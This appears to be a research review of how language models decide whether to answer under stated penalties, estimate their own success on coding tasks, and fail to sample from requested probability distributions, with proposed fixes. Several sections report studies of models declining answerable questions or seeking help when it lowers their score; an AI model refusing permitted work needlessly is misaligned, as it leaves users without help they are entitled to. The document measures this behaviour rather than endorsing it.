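o4-mini answered more questions correctly than GPT-5-mini, but it also made nearly four times as many errors. When the prompt stated that mistakes carried no penalty, GPT-5-mini declined only 1.5% of the questions and overtook o4-mini, with 21.8% correct against 20.2%. It attempted an additional 62% or so of the test and its accuracy rose by 5.8 percentage points, so it was right on roughly 9% of the questions it had previously declined. If a correct answer earns one point, declining those questions is better when a wrong answer loses more than about a tenth of a point.

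Stating the penalty for a mistake makes a test fair, but users seldom state one. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that tests without a stated penalty are closer to everyday use, where a model has to estimate how serious a mistake would be.

### The same questions at different stakes

In *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?*, Wu, Tam and colleagues (2025) tested six models on the same multiple-choice questions under different scoring rules, all of which gave zero points for declining to answer. The models, all from 2024, were GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 1.5 Flash. The questions came from medical licensing exams, a general academic test (MMLU) and a graduate-level science test (GPQA).

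In the high-risk settings, a correct answer earned 1 point and a wrong one lost 8 or 4, so a model needed to be at least 89% or 80% sure for answering to be worthwhile. In the low-risk settings, a correct answer earned 4 or 8 points and a wrong one lost 1, so the threshold was 20% or 11%. Every question had four options, so a blind guess had a 25% chance of being right. That is above both low-risk thresholds, so a sensible model would never decline in those settings.

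The models adjusted far too little to the risk. In an extreme version, where a correct answer earned nothing and a wrong one lost a point, they declined only 6% to 42% of the science questions, although answering could not raise their score. At low risk they still declined some questions, even when a wrong answer carried no penalty.

To find the cause, Wu and colleagues removed the questions and left only a gamble with four options, one of which wins. In the extreme version of this task, the models declined 93% to 99% of the time. They could evidently compare a reward with a penalty when they knew the odds, but they had trouble when they also had to answer a question and estimate their own chance of being right.

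The researchers then tried splitting the task into steps. One prompt told the model to answer, estimate its confidence and weigh the expected values in a single response. Prompt chaining instead used three separate requests and passed the result of each to the next. The table gives average scores on the science questions as a fraction of the maximum.

| Method | Right +1, wrong −8 | Right +8, wrong −1 |
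|---|---|---|
| Stakes not mentioned | −3.66 | 0.41 |
| Stakes stated | −3.47 | 0.40 |
| Stakes stated, steps in one prompt | −3.43 | 0.39 |
| Stakes stated, three separate prompts | −1.31 | 0.36 |
| Decline every question | 0 | 0 |

Separate prompts helped a lot at high risk, mainly because they led the models to calculate expected values much more often. In one sampled response, a model with 95% confidence calculated that answering was worth 0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 8 = 0.55 points and answered. In another, a model with the same confidence skipped the calculation and concluded that the possible loss outweighed the gain. Even with separate prompts, the average score stayed below zero, the score a model would get by declining every question. At low risk, the same method reduced scores because the models declined questions they should have guessed at. Wu and colleagues recommend removing the option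 to decline in such cases.

Reasoning models had the same weakness. With a penalty of 8 on the science questions, OpenAI's o3-mini scored −1.74 when the prompt only stated the stakes and −0.52 with separate prompts. DeepSeek-R1's score rose from −1.41 to −0.23.

### Stated penalties and newer models

*Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) varied the penalty for a wrong answer much further, from 0.1 to 100 points, with 1 point for a right answer. At a penalty of 100, a model should answer only if it is more than 99% sure. The ten models tested included Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek-V3.2, and some of the questions came from *Humanity's Last Exam*. The models almost never declined, whatever the penalty. Telling them explicitly to base the decision on their confidence made hardly any difference.

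The models' stated confidence also stayed the same as the penalty rose, as it should. On *Humanity's Last Exam*, GPT-5-mini's stated confidence averaged 67% at penalties of 10 or more, where the threshold for answering is at least 91%, so it should have declined most questions based on its own confidence.

Wang and colleagues then replaced each model's decision with a rule to answer only when its stated confidence exceeded the threshold, L / (1 + L). GPT-5-mini's score, scaled to the size of the penalty, rose from −0.54 to −0.09, and Gemini 3 Flash's rose from −0.52 to −0.17. All ten models improved because the rule made their decisions follow their stated confidence, but all stayed below zero because that confidence was too high.

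Larger models did respond to the stakes in a test that Kalai and colleagues ran in February 2026. Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 answered the SimpleQA questions under stated rules equivalent to penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9 for a wrong answer. All four declined more often as the penalty rose. At a penalty of 1, knowing the rule raised Grok 4's score from 0.02 to 0.22 and GPT-5's from 0.05 to 0.18. But at penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero. The two studies used different models and questions, and either difference could explain why one found some adjustment and the other almost none.

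The February test also included a simple safeguard in which the model answered twice and declined if the two answers disagreed. Without a stated rule, the safeguard cut Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 71% to 61%, so a developer looking only at accuracy would reject it. With a stated penalty of 1, it raised the model's score from 0.46 to 0.55.

### Predicting success before starting a task

In the studies so far, a model could work out an answer before deciding whether to give it, but someone who takes on a job has to decide before doing the work. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (December 2025) tested this kind of decision with three experiments on programming in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*

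The first used 1,140 short Python tasks from BigCodeBench. Models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families estimated the probability that they would solve each task in one attempt, and separately attempted the tasks. Every model overestimated its success rate, although most gave higher estimates to tasks they could solve than to tasks they couldn't. Newer and more capable models were generally no better at telling the two apart, except in the Claude family, where more capable models were both less overconfident and better at telling them apart.

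In the second experiment, a model received nine contracts in a row, each for one programming task, and could accept or decline each one. A correct solution earned $1 and a failed one cost $1. Earlier contracts stayed in the conversation, along with the model's decisions, its code and the results. In its instructions, the model was urged to learn from this history and warned that some contracts were very hard.

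Barkan and colleagues drew the contracts from 271 tasks that all the models had solved and 193 that all had failed. Nine contracts can combine solvable and unsolvable tasks in 2⁹ = 512 orders, and the experiment used each order once, so half of all contracts were solvable. The uncertainty about each contract came more from ignorance than from chance, because the researchers already knew which tasks the model could do. Accepting or declining every contract would earn nothing on average, while accepting only the solvable ones would earn an average of $0.50 per contract offered.

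The October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet learned to decline. By the fifth contract it was accepting about half, and its profits rose. GPT-4.1, from April 2025, kept accepting at almost the same rate and made about zero profit. Over the nine contracts, Sonnet became no better at telling which tasks were feasible, while GPT-4.1 improved slightly, so better judgment of feasibility does not explain the difference.

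A model can earn more by being stricter, even if it gets no better at ranking tasks. In a made-up example, a model that accepts 95% of the solvable contracts and 90% of the unsolvable ones earns 0.5 × 0.95 − 0.5 × 0.90 = $0.025 per contract. If it raises its standard and accepts 70% and 30%, it earns $0.20, because the stricter standard removes many more unsolvable contracts than solvable ones.

The Claude Sonnet series and GPT-4.5 also increased their profits substantially. The larger Claude Opus 4 did worse than every Sonnet model. The newest models tested were GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, both from autumn 2025. No model fully lost its overconfidence, and after eight contracts all still predicted success more than half the time.

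### Were the choices or the estimates at fault?

Barkan and colleagues checked whether each model's choices were consistent with its own estimates. For each level of profit so far, they looked for a cut-off in the estimates above which the model accepted contracts and below which it declined them. These cut-offs predicted nearly all decisions, so the researchers conclude that the models chose approximately rationally and lost money because their estimates were too high.

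The cut-offs also showed that all the models were risk-averse. With $1 at stake either way, a risk-neutral model would accept whenever its predicted chance of success was above 50%. A model with a cut-off of 80% is indifferent between declining and taking an 80% chance of winning $1 with a 20% chance of losing $1, so it must weigh the loss four times as heavily as the gain. Risk aversion explains why Sonnet's acceptance rate fell sharply when its predicted success rate fell only a little, and it offset part of the harm from overconfidence.

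Rationality in this sense is a fairly lenient standard. A model that accepts almost every contract counts as rational whether or not it uses its estimates, because its choices fit a very low cut-off. The stakes also never changed, so a model that accepts everything above 70%, however large the penalty for failure, would pass this test. It would fail the one by Wang and colleagues, whose models kept answering as the penalty rose. Together, the two studies suggest that models can act consistently on their estimates at fixed stakes without adjusting properly when the stakes change.

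The researchers switched reasoning off for the first two experiments because a reasoning model could have solved the short tasks in its hidden reasoning before giving an estimate. The results may understate what such models can do with reasoning on. There was also no human comparison group.

### Losing track during a long task

In the third experiment, the models were allowed to reason. Ten models from OpenAI and Anthropic worked on 499 problems from SWE-bench Verified, in which an agent fixes a bug in an existing software project. Each model could make up to 70 tool calls, such as running a command or a test. After every call, it estimated the probability that it would eventually succeed.

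All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident on average as they worked on each problem, and only GPT-4o became substantially less overconfident. Barkan and colleagues had expected the estimates to improve. The Sonnet models' confidence rose quickly on problems they went on to solve, which at first improved their discrimination. Their confidence then rose slowly on problems they would fail, and their discrimination fell below its starting level. Reasoning models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, did no better than the others and sometimes did worse. An agent that relied on these estimates to decide when to give up would tend to continue with tasks it was going to fail.

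### Questions that nobody can answer

Some questions have a false premise or leave out necessary information, so a model could not answer them even if it knew more. For *UtilityBench*, Lei, Yang and colleagues (2026) combined 7,500 such questions with 7,500 answerable ones and tested 20 models, several of them from 2026. A correct answer or a justified refusal earned 1 point. A needless refusal lost 2 points, and the penalty for a wrong answer depended on how harmful the mistake would be. Other language models judged the harm by comparing questions with each other, and their ranking agreed fairly well with that of 25 people (a correlation of 0.71). The combined score runs from 0 to 1.

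| Model, reasoning off | Answerable questions correct | Unanswerable questions declined | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 61% | 80% | 0.735 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 75% | 62% | 0.730 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 70% | 82% | 0.779 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 62% | 92% | 0.823 |

GPT-5.6 Sol answered far more questions correctly than GPT-5 but also attempted more questions that had no answer, so its combined score was slightly lower. Reasoning similarly raised MiMo V2.5's accuracy from 60% to 74% but cut its justified refusals from 82% to 58%, so its combined score fell. Reasoning also made GPT-5.6 Luna more accurate and reduced its justified refusals, but its combined score rose.

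Half of the questions in this test have no answer, probably a far larger share than in ordinary use, and this favours cautious models. The ranking barely changes when the penalty for a needless refusal is between 0.5 and 4, but at 8 or more, models that attempt more questions begin to move up.

Lei and colleagues gave four models a short hint that refusing was allowed, which made all four more cautious and raised their scores. Asking the models to assess the risk of each question first had mixed effects. Judging how serious a mistake would be seems to be a separate difficulty from knowing whether one is likely.

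### Declining too often

A model that always writes "I don't know" never makes a false statement, but it is useless. Needless refusals can waste users' time or money, for instance when they have to ask a person instead. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses L points, and declining loses C points. If the model's probability of being right is p, answering is better when p − (1 − p) × L is greater than −C, which means p must be above (L − C) / (1 + L). When a wrong answer loses 8 points, this threshold is 89% if declining has no penalty and 67% if it loses 2 points.

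Models also ask for help when doing so is certain to lower their score. In *Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering* (2026), seven models could answer a question themselves or consult an expert. Under some scoring rules, consulting always earned fewer points than answering. For example, if a model's own answer earns 10 points when right and 4 when wrong, and the expert's answer earns at most 3, the model should answer even if it knows nothing about the subject. All seven models sometimes consulted the expert under rules like this. Deducting points for consulting made several of them ask for help more often, as did mentioning a waiting time that didn't affect the score.

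This is the reverse of the error that Wang and colleagues found, but the same remedy helped. With the candidate answers fixed, choosing between them by separately calculating the expected scores worked better than letting the models choose. Both errors come from comparing the payoffs badly, so models in general can't be described as too bold or too cautious.

### What training to decline costs

During training, developers can also reward a model for declining to answer. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong one 0, and "I don't know" an amount r between them. Answering is then better only when p, the probability of being correct, is greater than r. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) trained models on mathematics problems with different values of r. Moderate values of r substantially reduced wrong answers without a severe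 loss of accuracy, particularly in larger models.

*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) gave Qwen3-8B the same full reward for admitting uncertainty as for answering correctly. Under this reward alone, a model could earn the maximum by declining every question. Qwen3-8B instead declined 55% of the questions in a trivia test and 27.5% of the graduate-level science questions. Its accuracy on the questions it attempted rose from 22% to 40% in trivia and from 49% to 61% in science.

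Before training, the model rarely declined, so out of 100 science questions it got about 49 right and 51 wrong. Afterwards it got about 44 right and 28 wrong. Having 5 fewer correct answers and 23 fewer mistakes is worthwhile if a mistake does more than about a quarter as much harm as a correct answer does good. The original model might be more useful to someone who checks every answer anyway.

A fixed reward for declining trains one level of caution into a model, whatever the user needs. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) instead puts the required confidence in the prompt and changes the reward to match. At a requirement of 85%, a correct answer earns 0.15, a wrong one loses 0.85 and declining earns nothing, so answering has a positive expected reward only when the chance of being correct is above 85%. The model must still identify when its chance is that high, and the reward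 does not guarantee that it will.

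## Producing a coin flip or a die roll

A language model that simulates a fair coin has to answer heads and tails equally often, without estimating or looking up anything. Only a long series of answers can show whether it does.

### Valid answers that never vary

Toney-Wails and Wails (2025), in *Certain but not Probable?*, gave GPT-4.1 and a DeepSeek model ten requests, such as to flip a coin, roll a die, draw a card or pick a Shakespeare play. Each request had a plain version and a version with a cue such as "fair" or "uniformly at random", and each model answered each version five times. Every answer was a valid outcome, but each model answered "heads" in all ten of its coin flips and "4" in all ten of its die rolls. The chance of ten heads in a row with a fair coin is 1 in 1,024, and the chance of ten 4s in a row with a fair die is about 1 in 60 million.

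GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek both gave "heads" a token probability of at least 0.998, with or without the word "fair" in the prompt, when it should have been 0.5. For the die, GPT-4.1 gave its answer a probability of 0.96, or 0.92 with "fair", instead of 0.17. DeepSeek's figures for the die were only 0.3 and 0.59, which are hard to reconcile with its ten identical rolls. Asking for a random choice sometimes made the output less random, as when DeepSeek's average probability for the card it drew rose from 0.6 to 0.99.

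Yang and Zhang (2025) tested unequal odds in *Failure to Mix*. They asked models to write "1" with a given probability and "0" otherwise, and repeated each request in 100 separate calls. When they asked for a "1" 45% of the time, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote it in 2 calls out of 100. Models almost always wrote "0" at 49% and almost always wrote "1" just above 50%. Raising Gemini's temperature to 2, the maximum, had essentially no effect, and the seven other models tested showed the same sudden switch. The requested odds also overrode strong preferences for particular words. Gemini favoured "sun" over "moon" at equal odds, but never chose "sun" when the prompt gave it 49%.

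Always choosing the likelier option would produce the most correct guesses in a guessing game. Suppose a coin lands heads 70% of the time. Someone who always guesses heads is right 70% of the time, while someone who guesses heads in 70% of the rounds is right in only 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of them. When asked to simulate such a coin, the models respond as if they had been asked to predict it.

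This does harm when many separate answers add up to a total. In an example from genetics, Yang and Zhang told five models that a fragment of genetic material matched genes A and B equally well. Earlier fragments had matched A 1,000 times and B 1,500 times, and the final counts were supposed to reflect both genes' true activity. A model should therefore assign the fragment to A with a probability of 40%. All five worked this out but then assigned the fragment to B nearly every time. If another 1,000 such fragments all went to B, A's share of the total would fall from 40% to 29%.

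### One long answer or many separate calls

A model that produces several results in one answer can adjust the later ones to balance the earlier ones. When Yang and Zhang asked for two results with a 49% chance of "1", the first was nearly always "0" and the second nearly always "1". The average was close to the target, but the results weren't independent, as real coin flips are.

Longer series have the same defect. If each draw has a 15% chance of being "1", ten independent draws contain exactly one "1" in 35% of series and three or more in 18%. The models' series varied much less, and usually contained exactly one "1", except for Qwen 3's, 98.8% of which contained none.

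Zhao, Du and Wang (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players*, ran a larger comparison of the two ways of drawing numbers. They asked eleven models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, to draw 1,000 numbers from each of 15 distributions, including a biased coin, the bell curve and several less familiar shapes. Each model did this once in a single long answer and once in 1,000 separate calls. A statistical test then compared the numbers with the requested distribution. A random source that followed the distribution would fail this test about 1% of the time.

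| Distributions passed | One long answer | Separate calls |
|---|---|---|
| Median model | 7% (1 of 15) | 0% |
| Best model | 40% (6 of 15) | 7% (1 of 15) |
| Models that passed none | 3 of 11 | 10 of 11 |

With 1,000 draws, the test is strict enough to fail a coin that misses its target by four percentage points. Most failures in separate calls were much larger. The coin was supposed to show "1" 70% of the time, and eight of the eleven models missed by 27 points or more. A model that always writes "1" would miss by about 30. The only success in separate calls was one model's pass on the coin.

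The quality of a model's draws can decline as the list in a single answer grows. Zhao and colleagues varied the list length for DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi K2. The fit to a bell curve improved at first as the lists got longer, then got worse, especially beyond 1,000 numbers.

The same weakness appears in ordinary writing tasks. Zhao and colleagues asked six models to write 1,000 medical quiz questions each and to spread the correct answers evenly over positions A to D. GPT-4o put 47% of them at B and 5.5% at D, so a student could score well above chance by always guessing B. In another task, the models wrote descriptions of people in coats for an image generator and had to follow census proportions. In GPT-4o's descriptions, 75% of the people were men (target 49.5%) and none were Hispanic (target 20%). Llama 3.3 gave 96% of its people green coats, although seven colours were supposed to be equally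 common.

### Describing a distribution and drawing from it

Models can apparently understand the requested odds and still fail to produce them. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) tested this, mainly on GPT-4o, in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*. They asked it 200 separate times to choose A with probability 70% and B with probability 30%, and it chose A every time. When they swapped the percentages, it chose B every time, so it was evidently reading them.

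GPT-4o followed a deterministic control instruction, "always output 5", in all 200 calls. Another instruction called for 1 and 5 with equal probability and never 2, 3 or 4. The model wrote 1 every time, which obeyed the ban but not the equal probabilities.

Jang and colleagues measured the error with total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the observed and requested shares. If A comes up in 100% of calls instead of 70%, and B in 0% instead of 30%, the distance is (0.30 + 0.30) / 2 = 0.30. The distance is 0 for a perfect match and 1 for two distributions with no outcomes in common.

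They then gave GPT-4o five tasks in two forms. In one, the model drew a single result per call. In the other, it wrote the probabilities in one call, and a program drew 200 results from them.

| Requested distribution | Distance when drawing | Distance when describing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5, equally likely | 0.743 | 0.045 |
| Fair coin | 0.475 | 0.020 |
| Two options, 70% and 30% | 0.300 | 0.010 |
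| Five options, mostly the first and last | 0.600 | 0.025 |
| Five options, mostly the first | 0.500 | 0.035 |
| Average | 0.52 | 0.03 |

The small distances in the last column are mostly due to chance. In 200 flips, even a perfectly fair coin's share of heads differs from 0.5 by nearly 0.03 on average.

GPT-4o did equally well, with an average distance of 0.03, when it listed 20 results in one answer. However, its lists were almost identical from one call to the next, and for the fair coin it tended to alternate heads and tails. Producing the right proportions in a nearly fixed order is closer to describing a distribution than to drawing from it.

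Better instructions for single draws barely helped. Jang and colleagues told the model about its bias, showed it 20 example draws and asked it to reason in steps, but the average distance never fell below 0.43. One prompt told the model to use a standard method, which is to produce a random number between 0 and 1 itself, then choose A if the number is below 0.70 and B otherwise. GPT-4o applied the rule correctly every time in this task, but the numbers it produced all lay between 0.23 and 0.65, so the rule always gave A.

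The recipe failed because it needs a random number to start with. When the researchers asked GPT-4o for a random whole number from 1 to 100, it wrote 42 in 78% of calls. When they told it not to pick 42, it wrote 37 in 52% of calls.

Most of these runs used GPT-4o, a 2024 model that is several generations old by late 2026. Jang and colleagues repeated the main tests on five other models. The next table averages the distances over the same five tasks.

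| Model | Drawing one result | Listing 20 results | Favourite number from 1 to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.52 | 0.03 | 42 (78% of calls) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.47 | 0.00 | 53 (89%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.47 | 0.01 | 47 (100%) |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.39 | 0.00 | 1 (33%) |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.35 | 0.00 | 42 (91%) |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.29 | 0.00 | 73 (11%) |

GPT-5.4 varied its answers far more than GPT-4o, using 59 of the 100 numbers in 200 calls. A uniformly random source would use about 87. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 47 every time, so newer models are not always better. All six models could lay out the requested proportions almost perfectly.

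The gap between describing a distribution and drawing from it affects social scientists who use language models as stand-ins for survey respondents. They typically describe a fictional person in the prompt, ask for that person's answer and repeat this for many people. Jang and colleagues did this with GPT-4o on 100 questions from real American opinion surveys. They also tested 100 pairs of a person and a question 50 times each, and GPT-4o gave the same answer every time for 57 of the pairs. The simulated survey results were an average distance of 0.46 from the real ones. Asking the model in one call how the population would answer cut the distance to 0.22. The remaining error is much larger than in the coin tasks because the model also has to estimate what people think.

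### How post-training reduces randomness

Pretraining teaches a model to match the frequencies in text, so its answers should follow the correct probabilities more closely before post-training than after. Jang and colleagues tested this on OLMo-2, a 7-billion-parameter model whose developers released a copy from every stage of training. The distances are averages over the five tasks.

| OLMo-2 after | Average distance when drawing |
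|---|---|
| Pretraining | 0.236 |
| Instruction tuning on example responses | 0.321 |
| Training on preferred and rejected responses | 0.411 |
| Reinforcement learning with checkable answers | 0.442 |

The distance grew at every stage. Post-training also increased it in three other model families, from 0.19 to 0.34 in Llama 3.1, from 0.20 to 0.45 in Mistral and from 0.20 to 0.54 in Qwen2.5. The pretrained models were already far from perfect, and all three did badly on the two tasks with five unequal options.

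More training is not harmful in itself. A version of Qwen2.5 with extra pretraining, much of it on code, did slightly better than the original pretrained model, with a distance of 0.17.

The pretrained models needed three solved examples in the prompt to perform the task, so the two kinds of model received different prompts. To rule out an effect of the prompt, Jang and colleagues kept it fixed and changed only the model. They took the difference between Qwen2.5's parameters before and after instruction tuning and added varying amounts of it to the pretrained model. The distance was 0.20 with none of the difference added, rose steadily to 0.46 with all of it, and reached 0.52 with 125% of it.

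Rewards for single answers may be part of the cause. Suppose a model writes A with probability x and B otherwise, and the two answers earn rewards of r_A and r_B. The average reward is

x × r_A + (1 − x) × r_B = r_B + x × (r_A − r_B).

This is a straight line in x. If A earns even slightly more than B, the average is highest when x = 1, so the reward pushes the model towards writing A every time. Developers usually add a penalty for moving too far from the earlier model, which weakens the push. Rewards can't be the whole explanation, because instruction tuning on example responses had already increased OLMo-2's distance before reinforcement learning began. Each stage builds on the one before it, so the experiment does not show how much harm each would do alone.

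### Why a higher temperature is not enough

Raising the temperature largely corrected the overly extreme probabilities that Kadavath and colleagues found after training with human feedback. The gaps that Jang and colleagues measured in GPT-4o are too large to correct this way.

The difference between two options' raw scores, measured in nats, is the natural logarithm of the odds between them. A gap of 14 nats between A and B means odds of e¹⁴ to 1, or about 1.2 million to 1. The requested 70/30 split means odds of 0.7 / 0.3, or about 2.33 to 1, so the gap should be ln(0.7 / 0.3) ≈ 0.847 nats.

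Since a temperature T divides the raw scores, it also divides the gap, so the right temperature satisfies

14 / T = ln(0.7 / 0.3), so T = 14 / 0.847 ≈ 16.5.

OpenAI's interface allows a maximum temperature of 2. At that setting, the gap in log-probability is still 7 nats, so the model outputs B about once in 1,100 calls.

Removing the maximum wouldn't solve the problem, because a high temperature also raises the probability of every unwanted token. Suppose 50,000 other tokens each score 30 nats below A. At T = 1, they almost never appear. At T = 16.5, each is about 16% as likely as A, so together they are about 8,000 times as likely as A, and the output is gibberish.

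Different requests also need different temperatures. When Jang and colleagues asked GPT-4o for a split of 50%, 30% and 20%, the gap between its top two options was 3.75 nats. A temperature of 3.75 / ln(0.5 / 0.3) ≈ 7.3 would correct the ratio between those two. A fair coin requires a gap of zero, and no finite temperature can shrink a nonzero gap to exactly zero.

### Accepting or rejecting an outside coin

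In *Flipping Against All Odds*, Xiao, Zenn and colleagues (2025) combine a model with an external source of randomness. Their method, verbalized rejection sampling, adapts a standard statistical procedure. A program flips a fair coin and shows the model the result and the odds the user wants. The model accepts or rejects the result, and the program repeats this until the model has accepted enough results.

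Suppose the user wants "1" 30% of the time and "0" 70% of the time. The fair coin produces too many 1s, so the model should accept every 0 but only 3/7 (about 43%) of the 1s. If 100 flips give 50 of each, it accepts all 50 zeros and about 21 of the ones, so about 30% of the 71 accepted flips are 1s.

The model still has to make a random choice, which it does badly, but only when the coin shows a 1. The decision about a 0 is deterministic. This reduces the effect of a mistake. If the model accepts 33% of the 1s instead of 43%, the final share of 1s is 25%, five points below the target. The same ten-point error in a direct draw would put the result ten points off.

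Xiao and colleagues tested 101 target probabilities, from 0% to 100%, with 100 results for each. The method reduced the average gap between the requested and observed share of 1s from 20 percentage points to 6 for Llama 3.1 70B. It also helped GPT-4.1 nano, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen2.5 72B.

To see what the outside coin contributed, the researchers removed it and always showed the model a 1. They adjusted the odds in the prompt so that the correct acceptance rate took the same 101 values. The gap was then 12 points, so the new prompt alone helped somewhat. Much of that improvement depended on a mistake in the model's arithmetic. When the prompt made the model calculate the acceptance rate correctly, the gap rose to 18 points, nearly as bad as direct drawing. With the outside coin restored, the gap was 7 points even when the arithmetic was correct.

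### Turning a random string into a choice

In *String Seed of Thought*, Misaki and Akiba (2025) tell the model to write a random string of characters and then calculate its choice from the string, so the method needs no outside source of randomness. The model works out for itself how to do the calculation.

For example, suppose heads should come up 30% of the time and the model writes "k7Qz". The standard codes for these characters are 107, 55, 81 and 122, which add up to 365. Dividing by 10 leaves a remainder of 5. If remainders 0 to 2 mean heads and 3 to 9 mean tails, the result is tails. With "w" (119) instead of "z", the sum would be 362, the remainder 2 and the result heads.

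A direct coin flip depends on one token, to which the model may give a probability near 1. A string has many characters, and each adds a little variation, so the flip can be nearly fair even if the characters are not perfectly random. Suppose each character independently has a 70% chance of having an odd code. A rule based on whether the sum of the codes is odd or even would give a 70/30 split with one character, but with five the sum would be odd 50.5% of the time. Misaki and Akiba prove more generally that the error shrinks towards zero as the string gets longer, as long as most characters are not too biased.

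The study tested five models from 2024 and 2025 on a coin with a 30% chance of heads. It scored them using Jensen-Shannon divergence, which measures how much two distributions differ, multiplied by 1,000. A model that always writes "tails" scores 117.

| Coin with 30% heads | Direct request | With a random string |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 117 | 9.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 111 | 3.5 |
| QwQ-32B | 110 | 2.5 |
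| o4-mini | 86 | 13.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 70 | 1.5 |

A real random number generator scored 1.9 with the same number of draws, so DeepSeek-R1 did as well on this task. With nine options, DeepSeek-R1's score fell from 138 to 18, compared with 14 for the generator.

The method requires a model that can do the arithmetic reliably, and models with fewer than about 8 billion parameters often can't. It can also fail if the model takes a shortcut, such as using only the first character, because that character may be the same nearly every time. Even when the method works, the model has to write many tokens to produce one coin flip.

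### Training a model to vary its answers

Prompts do not change the model's token probabilities for a direct answer. *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models* (Baldelli, Kuriakose and colleagues, 2026) presents calibration fine-tuning, which changes them by training the model on requests for one random number from a stated distribution. The method has two variants.

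In the soft-target variant, a program calculates the correct probability of every next token, and training moves the model's probabilities towards these values. For example, suppose 8, 9, 10 and 11 should be equally likely and each digit is one token. The first token should be "8" with probability 25%, "9" with 25% and "1" with 50%. After a "1", the next digit should be "0" or "1" with equal probability. In the hard-target variant, a program draws many numbers from the distribution, and the model trains on them as on any other text. This variant is simpler but takes about ten times as many training steps.

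Baldelli and colleagues trained 12 models, with 0.6 to 27 billion parameters, on 24 families of distributions and tested them on 12 others. Both variants reduced the error by a median factor of two to four, but they also tended to make the models worse at school arithmetic. On a combined score for general abilities, the soft-target variant lowered GPT-OSS-20B's score from 0.46 to 0.33 but improved some other models, such as Qwen3-14B.

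*Sample What You Say* (Arabi, Smith and Yadav, 2026) uses reinforcement learning instead. An ordinary reward doesn't suit this task, because neither "heads" nor "tails" is a wrong answer. The training method has the model answer the same request many times, then subtracts the group's average reward from each reward. Giving every answer the same score for how well the group matches the target would therefore reduce all the rewards to zero, leaving the model nothing to learn from.

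They therefore reward each answer according to how rare its result is in the rest of the group. If q is the requested probability of the result and s is its share among the other answers, the reward is 2(q − s). Suppose a coin should show heads 70% of the time, and a group of 64 answers contains 60 heads and 4 tails. For a "tails" answer, 3 of the other 63 are also tails, so the reward is 2 × (0.30 − 0.048) = 0.50. For a "heads" answer, 59 of the other 63 are also heads, so the reward is 2 × (0.70 − 0.937) = −0.47. Training then makes tails more likely.

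Under this formula, the model learns nothing when all 64 answers are heads, because each earns 2 × (0.70 − 1) = −0.60 and subtracting the average leaves zero. The model has to produce some tails before it can learn to produce more, which could be a serious obstacle if it writes "heads" a million times for every "tails".

Arabi and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small model that was very bad at the task. Before training, it assigned heads a token probability of 68% when given a coin with a 0.5% chance of heads. Training reduced this to 4%. The researchers measured error as total variation distance minus the distance a perfect source would have with the same number of draws.

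| Method | Error on unseen families of distributions | General knowledge test | Instruction-following test |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.589 | 58.4% | 51.2% |
| Best temperature for each target | 0.478 | 58.4% | 51.2% |
| Training directly on the correct probabilities | 0.406 | 48.2% | 28.1% |
| Reward for underrepresented results | 0.376 | 58.3% | 52.8% |

The new reward gave the lowest error on unseen families and largely preserved the model's other abilities. On most of the families used in training, the error fell much further, from 0.477 to 0.101, so the model had learned more about the kinds of distribution it practised on than about drawing in general. The temperature row overstates how well that method works, because the researchers chose each temperature after looking at the correct answer. Even so, the method removed only 19% of the error.

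This small model was also an exception to the finding that models describe distributions well. It named the type of distribution and its parameters correctly for most families, but when it had to write out the probabilities, they were as wrong as its draws. Asking a model to describe a distribution and then drawing from that description with a program therefore works only if the model can calculate the probabilities.

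### When a random number generator is available

When the odds are known, the simplest remedy is to call a random number generator, which takes little compute and is exact for practical purposes. In the tests by Jang and colleagues, GPT-4o's average distance was 0.03 when it described the probabilities and a program made the draws. Yang and Zhang report that Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 wrote correct code for a biased coin when explicitly asked to use code, though they give no figures.

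A generator can also help with larger writing tasks if it makes the random choices before the model starts. For a quiz, a program can pick the letter B at random and instruct the model to put the correct answer there. For a set of written portraits, it can pick a woman, a height of 172 centimetres and a green coat, and leave the description to the model. The model then follows a deterministic instruction, like "always output 5".

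This requires someone to notice that the task calls for chance. In the genetics example, the prompt didn't mention a random draw, and the models calculated the 40% themselves but did not act on it. Yang and Zhang point out that in complex tasks a model may fail to identify where to use random code, or how to express its options and their odds as numbers.

A generator is also of little use when nobody can list the options. Baldelli and colleagues give the example of a user who asks for a random city. A program could choose one from a list, but similar requests might be for character names, story plots or ideas for an experiment. When Gemma 3 27B answered 102 open-ended requests 100 times each, only 6% of its answers were distinct, compared with 40% after soft-target training.

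More variety does not always improve answers. The same training raised GPT-OSS-20B's share of distinct answers from 36% to 73%, but lowered its score on NoveltyBench, a test that rewards answers for being both different and useful, from 3.8 to 2.2. Misaki and Akiba found that String Seed of Thought improved both variety and usefulness for DeepSeek-R1 on part of the same test. The average number of distinct answers out of eight rose from 4.7 to 6.2, and the usefulness score rose from 5.2 to 5.9. Open-ended requests have no agreed target distribution, so neither result shows that the models gave each possible answer the right probability.

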